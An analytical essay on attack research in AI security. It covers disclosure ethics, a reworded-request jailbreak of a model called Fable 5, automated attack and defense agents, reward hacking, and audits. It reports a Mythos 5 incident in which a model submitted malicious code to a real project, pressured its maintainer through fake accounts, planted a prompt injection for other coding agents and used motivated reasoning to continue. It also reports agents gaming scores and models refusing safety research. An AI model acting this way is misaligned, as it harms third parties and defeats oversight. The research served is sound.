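Even a realistic attack can do harm if the wrong people learn about it too soon. Carlini decides when to publish largely by how easy the flaw is to patch, which he treats as a spectrum. A website's owner can often fix a flaw for every user at once, so a researcher should report it privately and wait before publishing. If someone broke AES, a widely used encryption standard, no patch could protect encrypted files that attackers had already copied. Waiting would only lead people to encrypt more files with a broken method, so the researcher should publish quickly.

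As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the enrollment system that would have let him change the records of any student who visited a web page he controlled. The people who built the system had left and students had to use it, so he kept quiet for four years. After he and his colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the interface. They also found that they could corrupt training data for less than $100 by buying expired web addresses that had once hosted images. They warned the dataset owners, then published because other datasets could have the same problem.

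Carlini's most bitter dispute over publication was about Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago. Artists use Glaze to add a subtle pattern to their pictures before posting them online. The pattern is supposed to spoil any model trained on the pictures. Carlini helped write a paper showing that this protection was fairly easy to remove. He sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but he didn't wait for them to develop a fix.

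Carlini reasoned that Glaze, like AES, can't be patched. Artists can't update copies that other people have already downloaded, and a company can save those copies until someone discovers how to remove Glaze's pattern. A better version of Glaze would protect only new pictures. Each day the attack went unpublished, more artists might post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Zhao criticized Carlini on a public Discord server with 15,000 members, and Carlini understood Zhao to be accusing him of not caring about improving security. *Why I attack* is Carlini's response, so it gives only his side.

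Publishing also carried a risk, because it could teach the method to people who would never have worked it out. The size of that risk depends largely on how likely someone else was to find the method, as in Rescorla's calculation for software flaws. Carlini calls the attack quite simple, and anyone with saved pictures could wait years for a method to appear, so he was probably right to publish early. The decision would be harder if the attack took rare skill and the tool still stopped most people from using the pictures.

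If the developer hosts the model, it can patch a jailbreak quickly, so researchers have a good reason to report the jailbreak privately first. If people have downloaded the model, a private report protects only future versions, but publishing the exact prompt would still help people misuse the current one.

### The Fable 5 export controls

A private report can also have consequences far beyond the flaw. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but has stronger safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported what they described as a jailbreak to Anthropic.

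*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, then imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

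The security expert Katie Moussouris read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

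Officials thought this was serious. An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and the outlet reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Moussouris didn't consider the workaround a bypass, because defenders need a model to fix code and test the fixes. She was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

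The technical evidence favors the critics of the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris also thought other models could do the same, and she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. The finding showed that rewording a request could get past a safeguard, but not that this gave users any dangerous ability they lacked before.

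The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defensive work that triggered the new safeguard now went to a weaker model. As a bug report, the attack led to a quick patch, but the patch stopped little that attackers couldn't already do with other models and made the product worse for defenders.

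The episode could also make companies and researchers more cautious about reporting minor jailbreaks, since a report might lead to a whole product being taken offline. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can learn about it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of zero. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

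Such a scale helps developers decide what to fix first, but researchers shouldn't use it to choose projects. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a public forum gets the maximum score for how easily people can learn about it, yet finding it again would teach defenders nothing new. An attack that took months of specialist work would score low on the same measure, even if it revealed a new kind of weakness.

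### Two proposals

Suppose a research group has six months and two ideas. In the role-play project, the group would have a language model write thousands of new fictional scenarios for harmful requests, then test them on three older open models. It expects to raise the attack success rate from 60 to 65 percent. In the SecPO project, the group would train a new model to attack SecPO, Chen and colleagues' defense against prompt injection, then work out why the successful attacks worked.

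Defenders would learn almost nothing from the role-play project, because they already know that role-play works on such models. They would learn something from the SecPO project either way. If most attacks succeeded, other teams would know not to rely on SecPO. If most failed, the evidence for SecPO would be stronger, provided the attacker could beat the undefended model and older defenses such as Meta SecAlign.

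Someone also has to be able to act on the result. Nobody could patch the old open models already in use, but SecPO's inventors could change their training method and other teams could choose a different defense. The group could show the inventors its results before publishing, which would give them time to respond and reduce the risk of misuse.

How the group carries out the SecPO project will determine whether the remedy stops more than the reported attacks. A list of 60 successful injections might lead only to 60 patches. If most of the injections again disguised the attacker's action as part of the user's task, the inventors could train the model to check whether each action is necessary for the task, which might also stop injections nobody has written yet.

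The role-play project could still be useful as training data, because an attack's success rate is a poor guide to its defensive value and role-play examples did well in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The group would need to train a current model on some of the scenarios, then measure whether it resisted other kinds of attack without refusing harmless requests more often. It could try this with a hundred scenarios before writing thousands.

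## Attack research done by AI systems

Carlini argues for attack research partly because few people test other people's defenses. AI agents can now do some of this testing for a few dollars per defense. As agents improve, an hour of human attack research becomes less valuable where an agent would have found the same attack.

### Breaking image defenses automatically

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents can break defenses for image classifiers on their own. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how far it may change each pixel. The agent breaks the defense if the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this without human judgment.

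The best combination of agents broke 87 percent of the exercise defenses, which are short, clean programs from a self-study course, but only 37 percent of the defenses in real research code. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75 and 79 percent, but on real code Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13 percent and Opus 4 broke 30 percent.

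In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent at the time, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of 51 real defenses running in a usable form and could calculate gradients through 22, so it failed on more than half before it could try an attack. A single-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The agents also never found a way around obfuscated gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had published remedies in 2018.

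These scores are for models released by mid-2025. Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, which newer models handle much better, so current agents would probably break many more of the defenses. In the first version, each attempt on a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, whereas Carlini needed up to two days to judge one. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defense, because conferences usually want an attack paper to break many defenses or reveal a new kind of failure. Agents could therefore do useful work that people have little reason to do.

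### How Claudini improves attack algorithms

The agents in AutoAdvExBench applied standard attacks to new defenses. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to invent better attack algorithms. The agents started from GCG, which uses gradients to search for strings that make a model produce a chosen text, and from more than 30 related methods. A method's score was its loss, which measures how unlikely the model still considers the chosen text. At a loss of zero, the model is certain to produce it.

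In most of the experiments, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, which repeated four steps:

1. It read the code and results of the existing methods.
2. It proposed a new algorithm and wrote it as a program.
3. It ran the program under a fixed compute budget, so that an algorithm couldn't win just by searching for longer.
4. It examined the result, added the method to the library and started again.

A run went through about 100 methods. People could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

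The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and Panfilov and colleagues tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best older method got 19 of the 40 past the safeguard, while the best methods from two separate runs got 30 and 32 past it.

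For the second test, the agent developed attack algorithms by trying to make three small models produce random text. Panfilov and colleagues then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm made it print the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best older method succeeded in 82 percent. An earlier abstract, on the website of the research training program MATS, put the best older method at 56 percent. The revised comparison includes older methods whose settings a program had tuned, so poor settings probably explain much of the original gap. The result also adds little to what was known about Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues had already beaten without using gradients.

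Most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of published methods and tuning the settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a stalled search. To find out how much the agents depended on human work, Panfilov and colleagues took away the library and left only GCG and internet access. The best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. These increases understate the dependence, because Opus found another published method online and used it.

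Someone also has to check the results. Late in one run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to game the score, for example by trying many random starting points and using a longer string than the rules allowed. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains didn't carry over to the requests held back for testing.

Agents may do better when they have more freedom to change their methods. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) compared agents that could only adjust an attack's settings, agents that could choose from a library, and agents that could rewrite the attack program. Each increase in freedom led to new kinds of attack, and the attacks worked across five families of models.

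### Finding out why production agents fail

A defender can't tell why an attack worked just from seeing it succeed. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for explanations. They tested it on Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents that can edit files and run commands. They ran these agents with three Chinese models. Before each attempt, a research agent writes down why the attack should work and what observation would disprove that explanation. It keeps an explanation only if at least three tests confirm it and confirmations clearly outnumber refutations.

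The system found 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. In the largest family, the coding agent accepts a claim of permission without checking it. With one attempt per new task, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for the strongest older search method. When the research agent no longer had to say what would prove it wrong, the success rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

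Part of the advantage came from better models. When Mao and colleagues reran their system with the same model the older methods used, it tied with the best older method on one benchmark and led by 1 and 11 points on the other two.

Mao and colleagues then designed one patch for each family of attacks, aimed at the condition that made those attacks possible. One patch, for instance, checks for permission before any privileged action. Together the patches cut the attacks' success rate on one benchmark from about 76 to 35 percent, 14 points lower than with the best general-purpose defense. Because each patch covers a whole family, the attacks are much more useful as bug reports. But Mao and colleagues tested the patches on attacks written before the patches existed, and an attacker who adapted to the patches would probably succeed more often.

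### A cheap adaptive test for every defense

Panfilov and colleagues argue that nobody should believe a new defense's robustness claims until it has withstood attacks by research agents. This is a reasonable minimum, because the usual excuse for skipping adaptive tests was that they took too much time and expertise. AutoDojo, the automated test of prompt injection defenses, gives its attacker only six rounds per target. Ma and colleagues found that it matched or beat four earlier automated attacks with the same number of queries against every defense except one. Users can add a new attack by supplying examples or a short description, so an idea from one paper can quickly become part of the test for every defense.

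Automated tests can still make a weak defense look strong. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that the results depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. Stronger models wrote better attacks, but models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. The method also matters, since against one small model a search run by a language model succeeded 45 percent of the time and GCG only 24 percent. Inventors who tested their defense with GCG, or with an attacking model that often refused, could easily conclude that it works. Conferences could reduce this risk by having reviewers, rather than the inventors, run the attacking agent.

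### What is left for human attack researchers

Papers that slightly improve a known attack lose the most value. Rando already thought that defenders learned little from them, and an agent can now produce such improvements in a hundred tries. Panfilov and colleagues urge anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with older attacks that an agent has tuned. An attack that beats only the default version of GCG may offer only what an agent could have found overnight.

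New ideas may become more valuable, at least for now. The agents did far better with a library of human work, so a new kind of attack gives every later agent something to combine with the rest. But people may lose their advantage in finding new ideas. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their agents had few because the setup made them run a whole attack to test each idea, whereas a person would try out parts of it first. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts routinely beat automated attacks on language models, but that gap is closing.

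People can also ask questions that a search for successful attacks doesn't answer. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to a given one, while others tell the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. With the PIGuard filter in place, attacks succeeded on 17 percent of the fully specified tasks and 54 percent of the open-ended ones. Agents produced the attacks, but people had to think of the categories. Developers can use the result to see where a filter is least reliable and they need to restrict the agent's actions instead.

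### Attackers have the same tools

These methods are also available to anyone who wants to misuse them, and keeping the best closed models from writing attacks wouldn't prevent this. In the Claudini experiments, Kimi K2.6, an open model that anyone can download, did about as well as Opus 4.6. Kimi's best algorithm also succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

For now, the algorithms from Claudini need gradients, so they work only on models whose parameters the attacker has. Attack strings made on such models don't necessarily work on other models. Hofer and colleagues optimized injections on small open models, but the injections didn't transfer to GPT-5. Attacks that a language model refined directly against GPT-5 succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. But Mao and colleagues' system needed no access to a model's internals, so keeping parameters private protects a model only partially.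 Automation hardly matters for the least protected models, because they are already cheap to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest area at $24.

If attackers and defenders both find flaws faster, the result depends on how quickly defenders can fix them. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at a rate of $a$ per day and defenders find it at a rate of $d$ per day. If both start at the same time and a fix takes $s$ days, the chance that defenders fix the flaw before attackers find it is

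$$\frac{d}{a+d}\,e^{-as}$$

With $a=0.01$, $d=0.03$ and a fix that takes ten days, defenders win 68 percent of the time. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at searching but fixes still take ten days, defenders win only 28 percent of the time. They would have to finish fixes in one day to get back to 68 percent. Automated attacks therefore help defenders much more if defenders can automate fixes too.

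### Automated defense research

Agents have also begun to do defense research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures in a small open model. Five agents worked in parallel and shared their results. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The best methods closed 67 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one on jailbreaks, and 79 percent on prompt injection.

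The agents also did better than people, although the comparison was uneven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The best of seven human ideas for jailbreaks closed 10 percent of the gap, and the agents passed that result after 14.5 hours. But the human participants couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

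These scores come from static benchmarks, so they don't show how the trained models would do against an attacker who adapts, which is a harder test. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and their methods also worked on one they had never seen, which is evidence against simple memorization. The checks for lost abilities covered knowledge, math and following instructions, so a model that had started to refuse too many harmless requests might still have passed.

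Other systems repair the software around a model instead of retraining it. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model studies an agent's failures and rewrites the rules that control what the agent reads and does. Four kinds of attack succeeded 1.0 to 15.4 percent of the time against this system, compared with 13 to 66 percent against handwritten defenses. The protected agent still completed at least 92 percent of ordinary tasks. Ruan and colleagues report that their system also did better than the handwritten defenses against two adaptive attacks.

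*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automated the patching of jailbreaks. The system searches for new jailbreak papers, summarizes the methods and adds them to what its filter looks for. If the filter misses an attack but a second check catches the harmful answer, the system stores the prompt to help it recognize similar ones. When it started with no stored examples, its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 percent after about 90 attacks. With its full library, it detected 94 percent of jailbreaks aimed at one model, compared with 72 percent for the best competing system.

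This could shorten the time between a published attack and a patch from months to days, but defenders would still be patching attacks one by one as new ones appear. Chang and colleagues tested mostly well-known attacks on three older models chosen for their weak protection. The system detected only 70 to 77 percent of the fluent rewordings that PAIR produced. It also learns nothing from the attacks that matter most, which are those that get past both checks.

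Automated defense research is only months behind automated attack research, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Agents also have fewer published defenses than attacks to build on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, found 271 candidate studies of attacks and 88 of defenses. After screening, it listed 116 distinct attacks and 63 defenses.

### Why defenses are harder to score

An attack on a fixed target has a clear score. Either the classifier gets the picture wrong or it doesn't, and a lower loss tells the agent that it is getting closer. A defense needs at least two scores, because a system that refuses everything is perfectly secure and useless. Ruan and colleagues combine them into one quantity for the agent to maximize:

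$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{safe}}+\lambda J_{\text{util}}\big]$$

$J_{\text{safe}}$ measures safety, $J_{\text{util}}$ measures how well the agent does its ordinary work, and $\lambda$ sets how much that work counts. Suppose defense A stops 99 percent of attacks and lets the agent complete 80 percent of its tasks, while defense B stops 95 percent and lets it complete 92 percent. With $\lambda=1$, B scores higher, 1.87 to 1.79, but with $\lambda=0.2$, A scores higher, 1.15 to 1.13. Experiments can't determine the right $\lambda$, because it depends on how much damage an attack would do and how much users need the lost tasks.

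The safety score also depends on which attacks the agent faces, so every candidate defense needs its own adaptive attack. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents tried 151 defenses against prompt injection. Running the rebuilt search attack on all of them, at less than $200 each, would cost at most about $30,000, which is expensive but possible.

Rando and colleagues pointed out that success is less clearly defined for jailbreaks than for images, so even the attacker's score is uncertain. Agents that do defense research also try to exploit unreliable scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

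Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a benchmark for it. They also expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow.

An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests the same limit. Researchers tested how much of a strong model's ability a weaker teacher model could bring out. Anthropic reports that two people recovered 23 percent of the possible improvement in seven days, and that nine agents then reached 97 percent in five more days for about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Attack researchers are well suited to designing evaluations because they have spent years learning how a defense can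 score well without being robust.

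## Whether withstanding attackers shows that a model is aligned

In most of the attacks described so far, a person set out to make a model misbehave. When someone tricks a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm, researchers call it misuse, because the harm begins with that person. Misalignment is when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, without anyone trying to make it do so. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

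Robust alignment covers both resisting attackers and behaving well in ordinary use, but a developer can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still delete a user's files to finish a task, and a model that never does anything unwanted by itself might comply with a dangerous request if a user pushes hard enough. Is success against attackers evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it?

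### Carlini's argument from the worst case

Carlini thinks it does. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told alignment researchers that he wasn't worried only about attackers, and that thinking like one is a good way to estimate the true worst case. If a malicious person can't get a model to deceive its user, the model won't just happen to start doing so. Written out in full, with two premises that Carlini left unstated, the argument goes like this:

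1. A determined adversary has tried to make the model fail in some way, and has not succeeded.
2. The adversary's search covered the situations the model will meet in use.
3. The search was good enough to find a failure if one existed.
4. Therefore the model won't fail in this way in use, even by chance.

The reasoning is valid. Let $M$ be the set of situations the model will meet, $S$ the set the adversary searches, and $L$ the loss. If $M$ lies entirely within $S$, then

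$$\max_{x\in M}L(f(x))\ \le\ \max_{x\in S}L(f(x))$$

so a low maximum over $S$ guarantees a low maximum over $M$. The third premise is needed because an attack can miss failures, as the first attacks on many image defenses did.

The second premise is a bigger problem for language models. Although an attacker can in principle send any text, so that $S$ contains everything, people who test for jailbreaks mostly ask for forbidden information in fairly short conversations. An agent may work for hours through thousands of tool results. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of long tasks in which the permitted way to finish is blocked. Ten thousand short jailbreak attempts might not reveal this, but 300 ordinary runs of such tasks would have a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once.

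Testers also can't easily reproduce some situations. If a model behaves differently when the consequences seem real, testers have to build a simulation realistic enough to pass for the real world.

A successful attack shows that a failure exists somewhere in $S$, but that failure may be nowhere near $M$, so the attack doesn't show that the model is misaligned. With about 100,000 possible tokens, the figure Carlini uses, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Many of them may work as jailbreaks, but no user will type one by accident.

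### How training attacks a reward model

Training can also expose failures, because it searches systematically even with no malicious person involved. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers usually ask people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

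Adam Gleave and his colleagues at FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that training a chatbot with a reward model makes the chatbot an attacker. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training reinforces that kind of answer. Even a fairly simple optimization process can exploit the error, without cunning or intent.

A reward model's rare mistakes matter more when a developer searches through more answers. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers is bad but mistakenly gets the highest possible score from the reward model. If the developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the ten include such an answer is 0.1 percent. With 10,000 answers, the chance is 63 percent, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

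Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings for every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized answers against a smaller model, its scores kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell. For the method of generating many answers and keeping the best, they described the gain in true quality with

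$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, so it measures how hard the developer has optimized. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is a gain of 1.2 at $d=2$, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 answers gives $d=3$ and a gain of only 0.9. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more improvement before the decline.

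These experiments measured the quality of ordinary answers, and a drop in quality is much less serious than a dangerous answer. But they show that optimization exploits a reward model's mistakes even when nobody is looking for them.

Gleave and his colleagues worry more about weaknesses in such helper models than in the main one. They argue that an aligned system that outsiders can trick isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can help repair itself, whereas a tricked reward model can train the main system to behave wrongly. They rated several approaches to alignment by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so. They rated training on a learned reward model as high risk, along with schemes in which AI assistants help people judge an AI's work. Imitating human examples was safer, because training then only pushes the model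 to match the examples, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance. Tools used only to check a finished model were also less risky, though some pressure to exploit them returns if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

These ratings are subjective. Developers can reduce the danger by stopping optimization early, or by collecting new human judgments as the chatbot changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gleave and his colleagues agree that fresh feedback helps, but warn that the main system may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to fool the people giving the feedback.

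Attacking reward models is probably the closest connection between adversarial robustness and alignment. It exposes errors that training might otherwise exploit, before the chatbot has learned from them. Jailbreaking the finished chatbot does much less to improve what it learned.

### The Mythos 5 incident

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without any jailbreak. The two results aren't directly comparable, because AISI tested Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. But they show that a good score against jailbreaks may reveal little about a model's unprompted behavior.

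AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 found an unrelated project on the public internet and submitted malicious code to it. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and planted a prompt injection aimed at other AI coding assistants. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

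In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have mistakenly believed they weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the episode in a simulation without internet access.

During long tasks, software periodically condenses the record of an agent's work into a summary, from which the agent continues. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet connection was real. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, letting the model continue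 for up to 50 turns each time. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

After about four clarifications indicating that the target was a real person, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared another in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

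Mythos 5 was the worst case, but across ten models, including several older and newer Claude models and two from OpenAI, 42 percent of the replays ended with the model continuing the attack. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Most of the others said that an attack would harm a real person and then often attacked anyway. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers.

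Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world, although its developer had released it in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, and called this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

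AISI's researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning that let it complete its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. If so, the model learned to exploit a flawed reward, much as Gleave and his colleagues feared. But the evidence is indirect, because AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The case is awkward for Carlini's argument. If testers had questioned Mythos 5 about the maintainer and given it enough of the facts, it would have answered correctly, and they might have concluded that it was safe. To find the problem, they needed to give it a long, frustrating task, but they didn't need to search for a clever input. If each run has the 9-in-43 chance of unsanctioned action seen in AISI's tests, ten ordinary runs of such a task would reveal the problem about 90 percent of the time.

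### Automated audits

Researchers have started to automate the search for such situations. In the second part of their study, Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran the exercises in Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model simulates the environment of another. In this case, Opus 5 made up the results of the tested model's commands. They then recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

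Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rates were 8 percent for Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. So the July incident was not a fluke, but the exercises closely resembled it, so we can't tell from them how the models behave in other kinds of work.

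A low rate can have several causes. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its score of zero is weak evidence of restraint. A more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email account or get past the test GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. Opus 5, by contrast, usually stopped because it reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful.

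Models may also recognize the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but the reasoning of newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or only better at spotting an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were made up, so its behavior in the simulation may not match its behavior on the real internet. Even so, it went beyond its instructions when it attacked the outside projects.

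Audits have also looked for other kinds of misbehavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, acting as coding assistants at an AI company, would try to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no attempts at sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research.

Developers can also search the records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found a fourth case when it checked relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts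 it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An advantage of searching records is that nobody has to invent a situation or wonder whether it is realistic. But the search can only find failures that have already happened, and the first pass would have missed any that left no sign of internet access.

Audits count as attack research if the term covers any work that mainly produces a better way to find failures. Audits and attack research both involve trying many situations and looking closely at those where the model nearly failed.

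Someone who is good at breaking models can easily run a bad audit. A jailbreaker may use any text that works, while an auditor has to stay within situations the model could plausibly meet and can't tell the model to misbehave, since that would test obedience. An auditor who searched only for the highest failure rate would drift towards contrived scenarios that are poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use. An auditor also has to measure how often failures happen. An attacker needs only one success in a million attempts if the jailbreak can be copied, but a developer who wants to know what an agent will do by itself needs to know whether it attacks strangers in 60 percent of runs or 0.3 percent.

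Auditors need the attack researcher's habit of distrusting good scores. Image defenses with obfuscated gradients looked robust because the attack couldn't get useful gradients, and a model that recognizes an audit can look aligned for a similar reason. The drop from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 needs investigating, because it could mean that Anthropic repaired the model or that the test no longer measures what it used to.

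### The security mindset

Some alignment researchers think the field should borrow the way of thinking behind attack research. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, illustrates it with a toy ant farm that came without ants. Buyers filled in a card with their address, and the company mailed them the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone you named.

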